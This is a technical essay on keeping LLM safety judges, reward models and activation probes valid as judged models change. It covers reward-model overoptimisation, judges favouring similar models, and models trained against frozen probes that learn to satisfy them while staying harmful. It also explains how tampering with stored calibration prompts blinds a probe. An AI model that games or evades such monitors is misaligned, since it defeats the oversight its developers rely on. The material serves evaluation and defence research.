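A judge's overall miss rate can change even if the new model only writes familiar kinds of responses in different proportions. Suppose stories make up 10% of the old model's harmful responses and 50% of the new model's. If the judge misses 36% of harmful stories and 12% of other harmful responses, as that classifier did in Eiras and colleagues' tests, its overall miss rate rises from 14.4% to 24%. A team that knows the miss rate for each style, and can tell which responses are stories, can adjust for the new mix without new labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that accounts for the judge's error rates, including a version that lets them differ between groups of responses.

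Reweighting can't help with a kind of response that is missing from the old labels. If the old model described a scam in prose and the new one writes the software for it, people have to label some of the software.

### Models that do better than their judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Each response has a true yes-or-no score, such as safe or unsafe, and a yes-or-no verdict from the judge. The team has human labels for a random sample and can collect as many verdicts as it likes. If ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the human labels, no unbiased estimate can make the labels worth more than

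1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. PPI++ approaches this limit as the number of verdicts grows.

The main result is that ρ² is at most 0.5 when a judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model responds correctly. Such a judge can at most double the value of the labels. A team with 500 labels and a million verdicts would do no better than a team with 1,000 labels and no judge.

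High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. In a constructed example, 50 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the judge agrees with people on 95% of the 1,000, so it makes 50 mistakes. At best, all 50 are false alarms. Half of the 100 responses it flags are then harmful, and adding its verdicts makes the human labels worth 1.9 times as many. If it makes 25 false alarms and misses 25 harmful responses, the factor is only 1.3. Dorner and colleagues show that for any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, there are error rates at which the judge's verdicts don't reduce the number of labels needed at all.

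In a safety evaluation, the limit applies whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the judged model gives harmful responses, even if the judge isn't a weak model. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95% of responses and the judged model gives harmful responses 30% of the time. The judge then makes one-sixth as many mistakes as the model, and under a more general version of the theorem the limit rises from 2 to 12. If the next model gives harmful responses only 3% of the time and the judge's agreement stays at 95%, the limit falls back to 2, so the judge is less useful for evaluating the safer model.

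Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The best possible factor was below 2, often well below, except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. Neither benchmark measures safety, although the theorem covers safety scores.

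Several things would escape the limit:

- Judging may be much easier than the task itself. Checking whether an agent deleted a file is easier than making an agent that never deletes the wrong one.
- A specialised classifier with plenty of training data may make fewer mistakes than the judged model.
- The team may choose which responses to label instead of sampling them all at the same rate. However, the first formula still applies within each group, and in tests at the frontier this rarely gave more than a twofold saving over ordinary sampling by group.
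- The team may reuse labels from an older model, as the Rogan-Gladen correction allows. This can save all the new labels, but only by assuming that the judge's errors haven't changed.

Without correction, a judge can put models that are better than it in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. When Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU, it badly scrambled their order but did not fully reverse it.

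A safety judge doesn't usually grade against its own answers, so an exact reversal is less likely. But a judge that can't distinguish working weapon instructions from nonsense could still overrate the safety of a more capable model.

### Predicting a stronger model's score from a few items

Benchmark predictors also depend on new models resembling old ones. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues) showed that 100 chosen questions could be enough to estimate a model's score on the 14,000 in MMLU. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) then tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could use the full results of some models, but had to predict each other model's score from its results on only 50 items.

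In one test, the researchers split the models at random. In the other, they fitted each method on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Item response theory (P-IRT) | 3.5 | 5.1 |
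| Item response theory with weighted items (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from earlier models how results on the 50 items relate to the full score. This works well until a new model doesn't fit that relationship. AIPW, which is closely related to prediction-powered inference, predicts the new model's result on every item and uses the 50 real results to correct the average. It beat the simple average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but its advantage there shrank from about 13% with 50 items to 2% with 200.

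Zhang and colleagues also claim that the simple average beats every other method when given twice as many items, but on their random split, averaging 100 items gives an error of 3.3 points and regression on 50 gives 2.9. The test on stronger models is also rather harsh, because it leaves a gap between the models used for fitting and those being predicted, whereas a new release may be only slightly better than the last one.

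Still, the results are a good reason for caution about safety predictors. Spagliardi and colleagues' method, described at the start, also uses item response theory, which was no better here than a simple average on stronger models. On a safety benchmark, a "stronger" model is one that fails less often than any earlier model, and developers hope to release such models.

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* presents a newer method that can use earlier models' responses even when those models answered different questions, and proves that it needs no more new responses than methods restricted to shared questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates the reliability of each prediction, partly from how much several predictors disagree. This could help flag unreliable predictions, although predictors can share errors, as surrogate ensembles do.

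### Judges that favour similar models

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses a score called CAPA to measure how similar two models are. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but the agreement expected by chance depends on the models' accuracy. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

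Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Accuracy explained part of the correlation between similarity and score, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

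This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would get a question wrong will tend to accept the same wrong answer from the model it is judging. The effect may be smaller for safety judges, which often have a written policy to apply.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, provides some direct evidence on safety. Its regression on 7,489 verdicts by individual judges allows for some judges being stricter and some models giving worse responses. Judges were still modestly less likely to reject responses from their own family of models. The regression compares judges only with one another, so it can't show whether a judge is too lenient towards its own family or the other judges are too harsh.

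The effect varies between judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Goel and colleagues found that judges, including Llama and Mistral models, favoured models that made similar mistakes, so a shared family may be a poor guide to similarity.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked two answers from their own model family, one of which was their own, an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. They ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher. The study doesn't isolate the effect on the other answer, but if judges favoured only their own, the family average should have been about half of 1.22. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has a cleaner design, in which no judge scores its own output.

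*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied judges that can read images and found that LLaVA-1.5 tended to favour its successors, which inherited much of its training pipeline. A company that uses an old model to judge newer versions from the same developer may therefore see improvements that other judges would not.

Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable.

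### Optimising against a judge

A judge can lose validity fastest when a developer trains the judged model on the judge's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

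At first, the large model's score, called the gold score, rose along with the proxy's. With enough optimisation, the gold score fell while the proxy's score continued to rise. For the method that keeps the best of n responses, the change in the gold score was

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones. The divergence for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

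If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, or about 150 responses. With 60,000 responses the gain is only 0.66, even though the chosen response has a higher proxy score. These values of α and β are invented, but Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to results with up to 1,000 responses and successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

Proxies with more parameters or more training data were more robust. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at nearly the same divergence, so in this experiment the larger model didn't exploit the proxy's errors more.

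Later work found the same problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small judges that reason before scoring with judges that don't. Models trained with either kind eventually got very high scores from their own judge while their scores from a much larger judge declined, though the decline was less severe with the reasoning judges.

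More human data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. If K isn't the constraint, increasing M from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the gain by only about 22%. The formula fitted their experiments very well, with an R-squared of 97% to 99%. It also implies that a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M, because further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

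All four studies used models in place of human judgment, so they show how quickly a proxy's judgments diverge from a stronger model's. Human judges might disagree with both.

A developer can also optimise against a judge without training on it. Suppose a team scores 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. If the judge's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, the share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is, on average,

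variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of judge errors)

This is the simplest explanation that Gao and colleagues discuss. If both standard deviations are 1 percentage point, half of the lead is real, so a version that looks 2 points safer than average is probably about 1 point safer. The team should therefore have people label some of the winner's responses after choosing it.

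### Comparing the old and new models

At a 2026 ICML workshop, Han, Jung and Lee presented *SURE*, a procedure for deciding whether to release a model update. A team using it fixes a set of safety prompts, declares which judge policy will supply the verdicts, and compares the old and new models' results prompt by prompt. The outcome is to release the update, block it or escalate the decision. An audit card records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how much the outcome depends on the choice of test, and a comparison with human labels.

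A standard exact test for paired verdicts, such as McNemar's, uses only the verdicts that changed. Suppose the judge flags the new model on 12 prompts where it passed the old one, and passes the new model on 3 where it flagged the old one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more of the 15 would be new flags only 1.8% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline. Because the test measures only the net change, it would pass an update that fixed 60 failures and introduced 40 new ones, so the team should read the new failures even if the update passes.

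Han and colleagues applied 12 judge policies to 10 pairs of models. Their test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations, and other paired tests almost always gave the same result. Depending on the pair of models, between 0 and 11 of the 12 judge policies led to a rejection. Han and colleagues present this range as evidence that the choice of judge matters much more than the choice of test. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges nearly all agree at both ends of the range. Pairs on which the judges split about evenly would be more informative.

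Their human check is more convincing. Five annotators labelled 300 cases, and the comparison showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. For example, a judge that passes everything would never block an update and would give the same result under any paired test.

### What pairing can't cancel

Pairing removes the judge's errors from a comparison only if the errors are the same for both models. In this constructed example, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts.

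| | Old model | New model, same judge errors | New model, different judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| Harmful responses missed | 10 | 10 | 45 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Responses flagged | 140 | 170 | 135 |

The new model gives 30 more harmful responses in both cases. If the judge makes the same number of each kind of error on both models, it flags 30 more responses from the new model, so the comparison is right even though both flagged rates are too high. In the last column, the new model often begins harmful answers with an apology, and the judge misses 35 more of them as a result. It then flags 5 fewer responses from the new model than from the old one, so the less safe model looks slightly safer.

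Even if the judge's error rates were the same for both models, the errors wouldn't cancel exactly. With the old model's rates, the judge would flag about 25 more responses from the new model than from the old one, when the true difference is 30. The direction would still be right, and dividing by Youden's J, as in the earlier correction, would recover the 30.

To expose the problem in the last column, people need to label both models' responses to a random sample of prompts, including prompts where the verdict stayed the same. Reading only the responses whose verdicts changed works when two judges score the same response. Here each prompt has two different responses, so that shortcut would miss any case where the judge passes both even though the new one is harmful.

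Suppose the judge's errors differ between the two models on 5% of prompts. Labelling both responses to 200 prompts would measure the resulting bias to within about 3 percentage points and cost $736 at StrongREJECT's rate. That margin might be too wide for the constructed example, where the bias is 3.5 points. Labelling both responses to all 1,000 prompts would reduce the margin to about 1.4 points and cost $3,680.

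### When does an update need fresh human labels?

A team can look for most of the warning signs before it pays for any labels:

- The new model writes in a format or language that the domain statement doesn't cover, or many more of its responses belong to a slice where the judge is weak.
- The flagged rate has fallen close to the judge's usual false-alarm rate. Most flags are then probably false, and the team should expect the judge to save few labels.
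- The new model has the same base model or developer as the judge, and the old one didn't.
- The developer used the judge, or a reward model trained on the same labels, to train the new model or choose between versions of it.
- The judge's score has improved, but the score from an unrelated judge has stayed the same or got worse.
- A benchmark predictor puts the new model beyond the best model used to fit it. The team should then run the full benchmark, and label some of the responses if a judge scores them.

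If none of these signs appears, having raters label a small random sample is still worthwhile, because the apology in the constructed example would not trigger any of them unless the team tracked apologies or used a second judge. The sample should include some of the old model's responses, mixed in so that raters can't tell which model wrote each response. If the raters now label the old responses differently, the human standard may have changed too.

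## When should a proxy be retrained, and what does retraining invalidate?

When fresh human labels show that a proxy's errors have grown too large, the team can keep the proxy for the uses where it is still accurate, recalibrate it, train it further or rebuild it. Recalibration changes the threshold, the correction or the estimated error rates, but not the weights. Rebuilding starts again from a base model. The best option depends largely on whether the reference, the judged model or the proxy's base model changed.

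| | New policy or simulation code | New judged model | Judge's base model retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | If relabelling changes few labels | If a labelled sample shows the old error rates | If the team has the weights |
| Recalibrate | Corrects the overall rate but can't teach a new rule | Usually the first thing to try | Only with the old weights |
| Train further | If new labels are scarce and the policies overlap | If the judge fails on a new kind of response | Only with the old weights |
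| Rebuild | If new labels are plentiful | If further training doesn't help, or a probe no longer fits the model | Necessary if the old weights are gone |
| Evidence that survives | Labels that are the same under both policies | Error rates on the old model's responses | Human labels, but no error rates for the new judge |

### When the reference changes

After a policy revision, relabelling a sample shows how many labels have changed, and the two-part error limit described earlier shows whether the old judge could still be accurate enough. If it couldn't be, recalibration with new labels can give a good estimate of the overall rate, but it can't fix individual verdicts when the new rule concerns something the judge's score doesn't reflect. For example, if a policy newly bans advice on hiding income from the tax authorities, and the judge gives such advice the same low scores as recipes, any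 threshold that catches the advice will also flag the recipes.

Training the old judge further may work better. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, call the equivalent for simulations *surrogate adaptation*. They trained a neural network to imitate llvm-mca, a program that predicts how long a processor will take to run a short piece of code. llvm-mca's predictions differ by 25% on average from timings on a real Intel processor. The researchers then trained the network further on those timings, which changed the reference from a simulator to a physical chip.

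The adapted network's error was as low as half of llvm-mca's. A network trained only on real timings did much worse with few of them and caught up only with the full dataset. A team with thousands of labels under its old policy and a few hundred under the new one is in a similar position, so it should probably adapt its old judge. If new labels are plentiful, starting from the old judge may not help.

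Before adaptation, a network of the same design as the adapted one had an error of 27.1% against the real timings, slightly worse than llvm-mca, which it was trained to imitate. This weakens Renda and colleagues' argument that, because the network starts as an imitation, llvm-mca's error is an upper bound on the adapted network's. An adapted judge similarly starts with the old judge's mistakes as well as the old policy's rules.

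They also tried a more conservative approach, which kept llvm-mca and tuned its 11,265 settings. This reduced the error only from 25.0% to 23.7%, but engineers could still reason about the program. Similarly, moving a judge's threshold usually improves the judge less than retraining does, but its effect on every verdict is easy to predict.

Some changes don't require retraining the proxy. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* (2026), Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li built a surrogate of a call-centre simulation and used it to train software that decides when staff should answer calls and when they should do back-office work. The surrogate predicts waiting times, abandoned calls and workloads, and a separate formula turns these into a reward for the software. When the researchers changed the formula, they could reuse the surrogate. Retraining the software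 took 90 seconds with the surrogate's help and 208 seconds without it.

The old surrogate was less helpful after the change, though. After training on it, the software needed fewer than 5 runs of the full simulation under the original formula but 55 under the new one. One possible reason is that the surrogate was trained on situations that arose under the old formula. Another is that the new formula penalised some waits above 1, while the surrogate's typical error in waiting times was about 1. Ghasemloo and colleagues also list changes in staffing and arrival patterns that a surrogate could handle if its builders planned for them, but they tested only the change of formula.

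A judge can have the same flexibility if it records separate ratings and a formula combines them, as in StrongREJECT. If the policy's owners decide that vague answers should count as harmless, the team can change the formula and recompute old scores from the saved ratings. The evidence that the ratings are accurate still applies, but the team has to validate the new combined score. If the new policy depends on something the judge doesn't rate, the team has to add a question to the rubric and have people validate the judge's answers to it.

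### When the judged model changes

If the judged model changes, a text-reading judge's old error rates are still valid for the old model's responses. Recalibrating with labels on the new model's responses is usually the best first step, because it keeps the judge's raw scores comparable. Further training makes sense if those labels show that the judge handles some kind of response badly.

Reward models need refreshing more often than most judges because developers optimise language models against them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, its responses became less like those the reward models had learned from. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of training and used them to update the reward models. The chat model went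 through five versions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to do with the preference labels from earlier rounds. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the current language model's responses, trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and optimised the language model against it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of human raters, and the reward models trained as proxies had 70 million or 160 million parameters.

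Training each proxy on the labels from every round worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. The experiments used small models and simulated raters, but the results are a good reason to keep old labels when rebuilding a reward model.

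### Do probes still work after an update?

Probes are more vulnerable to model changes because they read the model's activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks, including detecting harmful requests and personal information. It then applied 12 kinds of update to the models without retraining the probes, and ran 2,520 tests across six layers and five versions of each probe.

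Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of tests. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%, and in 54% when the model was also quantised. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The models therefore still represented the information, but the old probes no longer read it correctly.

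Two other studies found much smaller losses. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound alarming. He then tested them on each model's chat version and on a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The direction that best separated the two kinds of prompt rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on the main test changed by no more than 0.027 and sometimes rose. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested 16 public model updates and found AUROC changes of at most 0.006 at the layers they had selected.

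The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference. The fragile probes used only the last token before the model's answer, while the more robust ones averaged over several tokens or the whole prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) similarly found that probes for who wrote a text transferred well between base and post-trained models at positions within the text, but less well where the model forms its answer. The studies also differed in the kind of update and the amount of training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

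A stable AUROC can also hide a serious failure. In a constructed example, harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the same threshold flags 9% of the harmless prompts. AUROC doesn't change, because every prompt keeps its rank.

Shire and Kim found such failures in real updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed after the update. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. In the worst case, it rose from 1% to 15%. In nine further tests, mostly on updates between versions of a chat model, the rate at least doubled in two and more than halved in one. The update that more than halved it, from Mistral-7B-Instruct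 v0.1 to v0.2, also cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%. The two sets of tests used different input formats, so the results don't show that updates to chat models are safer.

A team can easily detect this if it has kept the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. Counting how many of them the probe flagged after each update identified 94% of the damaging changes in the first group, across all the layers tested, while a rule based on AUROC identified only 2%. Re-setting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target without new labels.

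Re-setting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the team re-set the threshold. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If someone replaces ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold lies above every harmless prompt's score. In the experiments, the probe then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

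*Realignment* is another repair that needs no labels. The team runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so the old probe can read them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, realignment repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. That is a low bar, but most of the reported scores are close to the original ones.

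Shire and Kim also tried realignment, which preserved AUROC. But the false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one type of map and in 13 with another. A team that realigns a probe should therefore check its threshold afterwards.

Developers can also try to build probes that are easier to transfer between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its relation to the activations of 315 anchor prompts instead of by its raw coordinates. However, the paper's test counts a probe as stale only if AUROC falls by at least 5 points, so it could miss the kind of threshold failure that Shire and Kim found.

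Rebuilding a probe that reads prompts takes less work than rebuilding one that reads responses, because a prompt's label doesn't depend on which model receives it. The team can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit a new probe without any new human labelling. In Tsatsos's tests, probes rebuilt this way had a modestly higher AUROC than the transferred ones, by 0.006 to 0.034.

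### When the judge's base model is retired

A team that has its own copy of its judge's weights can keep using the judge after the provider retires the base model, until the team has another reason to change it. If the judge runs on a hosted model, the team has to rebuild it when the provider retires that model, and the old error rates don't apply to the new judge even if the prompt is identical.

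A fine-tuned judge is often a base model plus a small set of LoRA weights, which may not work on the next version of the base model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of Qwen and InternLM on the same mathematical data. Activations in the attention layers were similar between versions, but those in the feed-forward layers differed noticeably. Even if the old weights load without an error, the team has to validate the combination as a new judge.

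Surrogate adaptation suggests a way to rebuild a judge with few human labels, which is to train the new model first on the old judge's verdicts and then on human labels. At StrongREJECT's prices, 100,000 verdicts from the old judge would cost less than $27, far less than human labels would. The team has to collect these verdicts before retiring the old judge. The new judge will also learn the old judge's mistakes, and training on human labels will correct them only if the labels include enough examples of them.

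The human labels remain useful, but the team can't use the same ones both to train the new judge and to measure its errors. If the company in the earlier example trains the judge on all 810 of its calibration labels, it has none left for measurement.

### What retraining can damage

After retraining, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, even if the new judge is better. The team has to bridge the old and new judges, as described earlier, or re-score its saved responses with the new judge.

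Retraining can also make the judge worse at cases it used to handle well. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses in English and 60% in French, and 80% of harmful responses are in English and the rest in French. Developers retrain it on French examples, which raises the French figure to 85% but lowers the English one to 82%. The judge now catches 82.6% of harmful responses overall, down from 84%. Llama 2's developers had a similar problem with their chat model. When they trained it only on the best responses from the previous version, it became worse at writing rhyming poems, so they added good responses from earlier versions back into the training data.

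A test set loses its independence when a team trains on it or repeatedly uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose ten retrained judges each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the team picks the one that scores highest on 200 test items. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 93% on average. The extra three points are luck and will disappear on new items. Reading the judge's mistakes on the test set and then writing training examples like them has much the same effect.

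The source of new labels can also make the judge less independent of the model it judges. Suppose a team can't afford human labels and has a language model from the same family as the judged model label the responses instead. The labeller marks 10 of 50 harmful responses as harmless, and the judge learns to do the same. If the same labeller also labels the test set, the judge appears to catch all the harmful responses, when it actually catches 80%. A larger test set labelled the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, so the test set needs human labels even if the training set doesn't have them.

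### Should a judge be frozen or updated?

A frozen judge is better than a retrained one for tracking a model over time, for the reasons given earlier. It also avoids the damage retraining can cause, and nobody can change it to make a disappointing result look better.

The main argument for retraining a proxy is that the responses it scores change, especially when a developer trains against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the scores of probes that detect harmful responses. When the probes stayed frozen, the models learned to satisfy them almost perfectly, but harmfulness on StrongREJECT stayed above 0.40. When the probes were updated after every training step, using the same labelled responses, harmfulness fell much further.

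New probes fitted to the finished models still detected harmful responses, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training. This is encouraging for monitoring, but the improved models rarely refused requests outright. They often misread harmful requests as harmless or produced disrupted text. An updated proxy can therefore be a better training signal and still fail to capture what its developers want. The frozen probes' failure was visible in the StrongREJECT scores because those scores weren't part of the training signal.

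Running a frozen judge and an updated judge in parallel has most of the advantages of each. In a hypothetical example, both judges initially catch 90% of harmful responses and pass 95% of harmless ones. Each month, a model gives 100 harmful responses and 900 harmless ones. In the first month, each judge flags 90 + 45 = 135 responses. In the second month, 40 of the harmful responses contain code. The frozen judge catches only 40% of those, but the updated judge has learned to handle code.

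| | Harmful responses | Frozen judge flags | Updated judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 135 | 135 |
| Second month, new kind of response | 100 | 115 | 135 |
| Second month, if retraining instead lowers specificity to 93% | 100 | 135 | 153 |

A team with only the frozen judge would think the model had become safer. In the last row, where the responses are all familiar but retraining has caused more false alarms, a team with only the updated judge would think the model had become less safe. In both cases the gap between the judges is a warning, and people can read the disputed responses, as in bridging, to find out which judge is right.

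An updated judge and a frozen one built from the same base model and labels may share errors, so the team also needs human labels on a random sample. It should decide in advance which judge's score to report as the main result, or it will be tempted to pick whichever looks better. Once the updated judge has passed its tests, it is usually better for decisions about current models. The frozen judge is a useful check while it still agrees reasonably well with people, and it should not be used in training.

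Llama 2's developers similarly compared their own reward models with a more general one trained on public data and saw no sign that the scores were diverging. They suspected that the repeated updates had helped.

### A release test for a retrained judge

A team can reduce the risk of retraining by testing each new judge on three sets of human-labelled responses. An old-domain set shows whether the judge has become worse on the domain it already covered. A new-domain set shows whether it has learned what the retraining was meant to teach. An anchor set measures how much the judge's scores will shift in normal use. The team does not train on the anchor set, use it to set thresholds or read the judge's individual mistakes on it.

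Suppose the company from the earlier examples retrains judge 3-B to handle rewritten requests in French, which were outside its domain. The numbers in this example are invented. Before training, the company decides that the new judge may lose no more than 3 percentage points of sensitivity or specificity on the old domain, with 95% confidence. On the new domain, the judge must meet the limits already in the company's domain statement.

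The first candidate does well on the French requests but raises more false alarms elsewhere. Of 400 harmless old-domain responses, it wrongly flags 16 that the old judge passed and passes 4 that the old judge wrongly flagged. The net loss is 12 responses, or 3.0 points. The standard error of this paired difference is

√(16 + 4 − 12²/400) / 400 = 1.1 points

The upper limit on the loss is therefore 3.0 + 1.645 × 1.1 = 4.8 points, and the candidate fails.

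The company raises the threshold using its calibration set and tests the new threshold on newly labelled responses. It can't reuse the first test set, because it changed the threshold in response to the failure on that set.

| Test set | Condition | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain, 400 harmful | Upper limit on loss below 3 points | Loss 0.5, limit 2.4: pass | Loss 0.8, limit 2.6: pass |
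| Old domain, 400 harmless | Upper limit on loss below 3 points | Loss 3.0, limit 4.8: fail | Loss 0.8, limit 2.3: pass |
| New domain, 150 harmful | Lower limit at least 70% | 123 caught, limit 75%: pass | 118 caught, limit 71%: pass |
| New domain, 200 harmless | Lower limit at least 85% | 184 passed, limit 87%: pass | 188 passed, limit 90%: pass |
| 500 anchors | None; measures the shift | Not scored | Flags fall from 118 to 108 |

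The anchors are a random sample from the company's normal evaluations, including rewritten French requests. The new judge removes 19 flags and adds 9, so its flagged rate is 2 points lower. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.1. The difference isn't quite significant, but that doesn't show the two judges are interchangeable. If the company joined the old and new scores, a chatbot could appear four points safer because of the new judge. The company therefore releases the judge as version 4-B and re-scores its saved responses.

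These tests are expensive. If 10% of responses are harmful, finding 400 harmful ones means labeling about 4,000 responses, which would cost about $7,400 at StrongREJECT's rate. Repeated attempts make a candidate that should fail more likely to pass. A candidate whose true loss of specificity is exactly 3 points has about a 5% chance of passing the specificity condition on each attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing it at least once in ten. The company should limit the number of attempts in advance and report how many it used.

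### How medical regulators handle planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a device. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan's procedures.

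The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks for three main parts: a description of the intended changes, the procedures for making them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The procedures cover data, retraining, performance testing and how updates reach users. The plan can't be open-ended, and a change outside it may need a new review.

A plan for the company's judge could allow retraining on new human labels for the listed languages and harm categories, followed by the release test above. It could also allow a new threshold under the same conditions. A new policy, a new base model or labels from a relative of a judged model would fall outside the plan and need a full validation. Setting these terms in advance would stop the company from deciding after a failed test that the condition had been too strict.

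The comparison with medical devices is limited because training a model against a judge changes the model to raise its score, whereas a scan doesn't adapt to the software that reads it. A judge's plan must therefore specify who may optimise against the judge and when this invalidates the old validation. It also needs rules for old scores, because people use judges to compare models over many months.

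The larger difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan and can enforce it, while a company that writes its own plan for a judge can also change it. The company could publish the plan before retraining and have an outside evaluator hold the anchors. The evaluator would run each candidate judge on the anchors once and return only the totals, so the company could not tune its judge to individual items.
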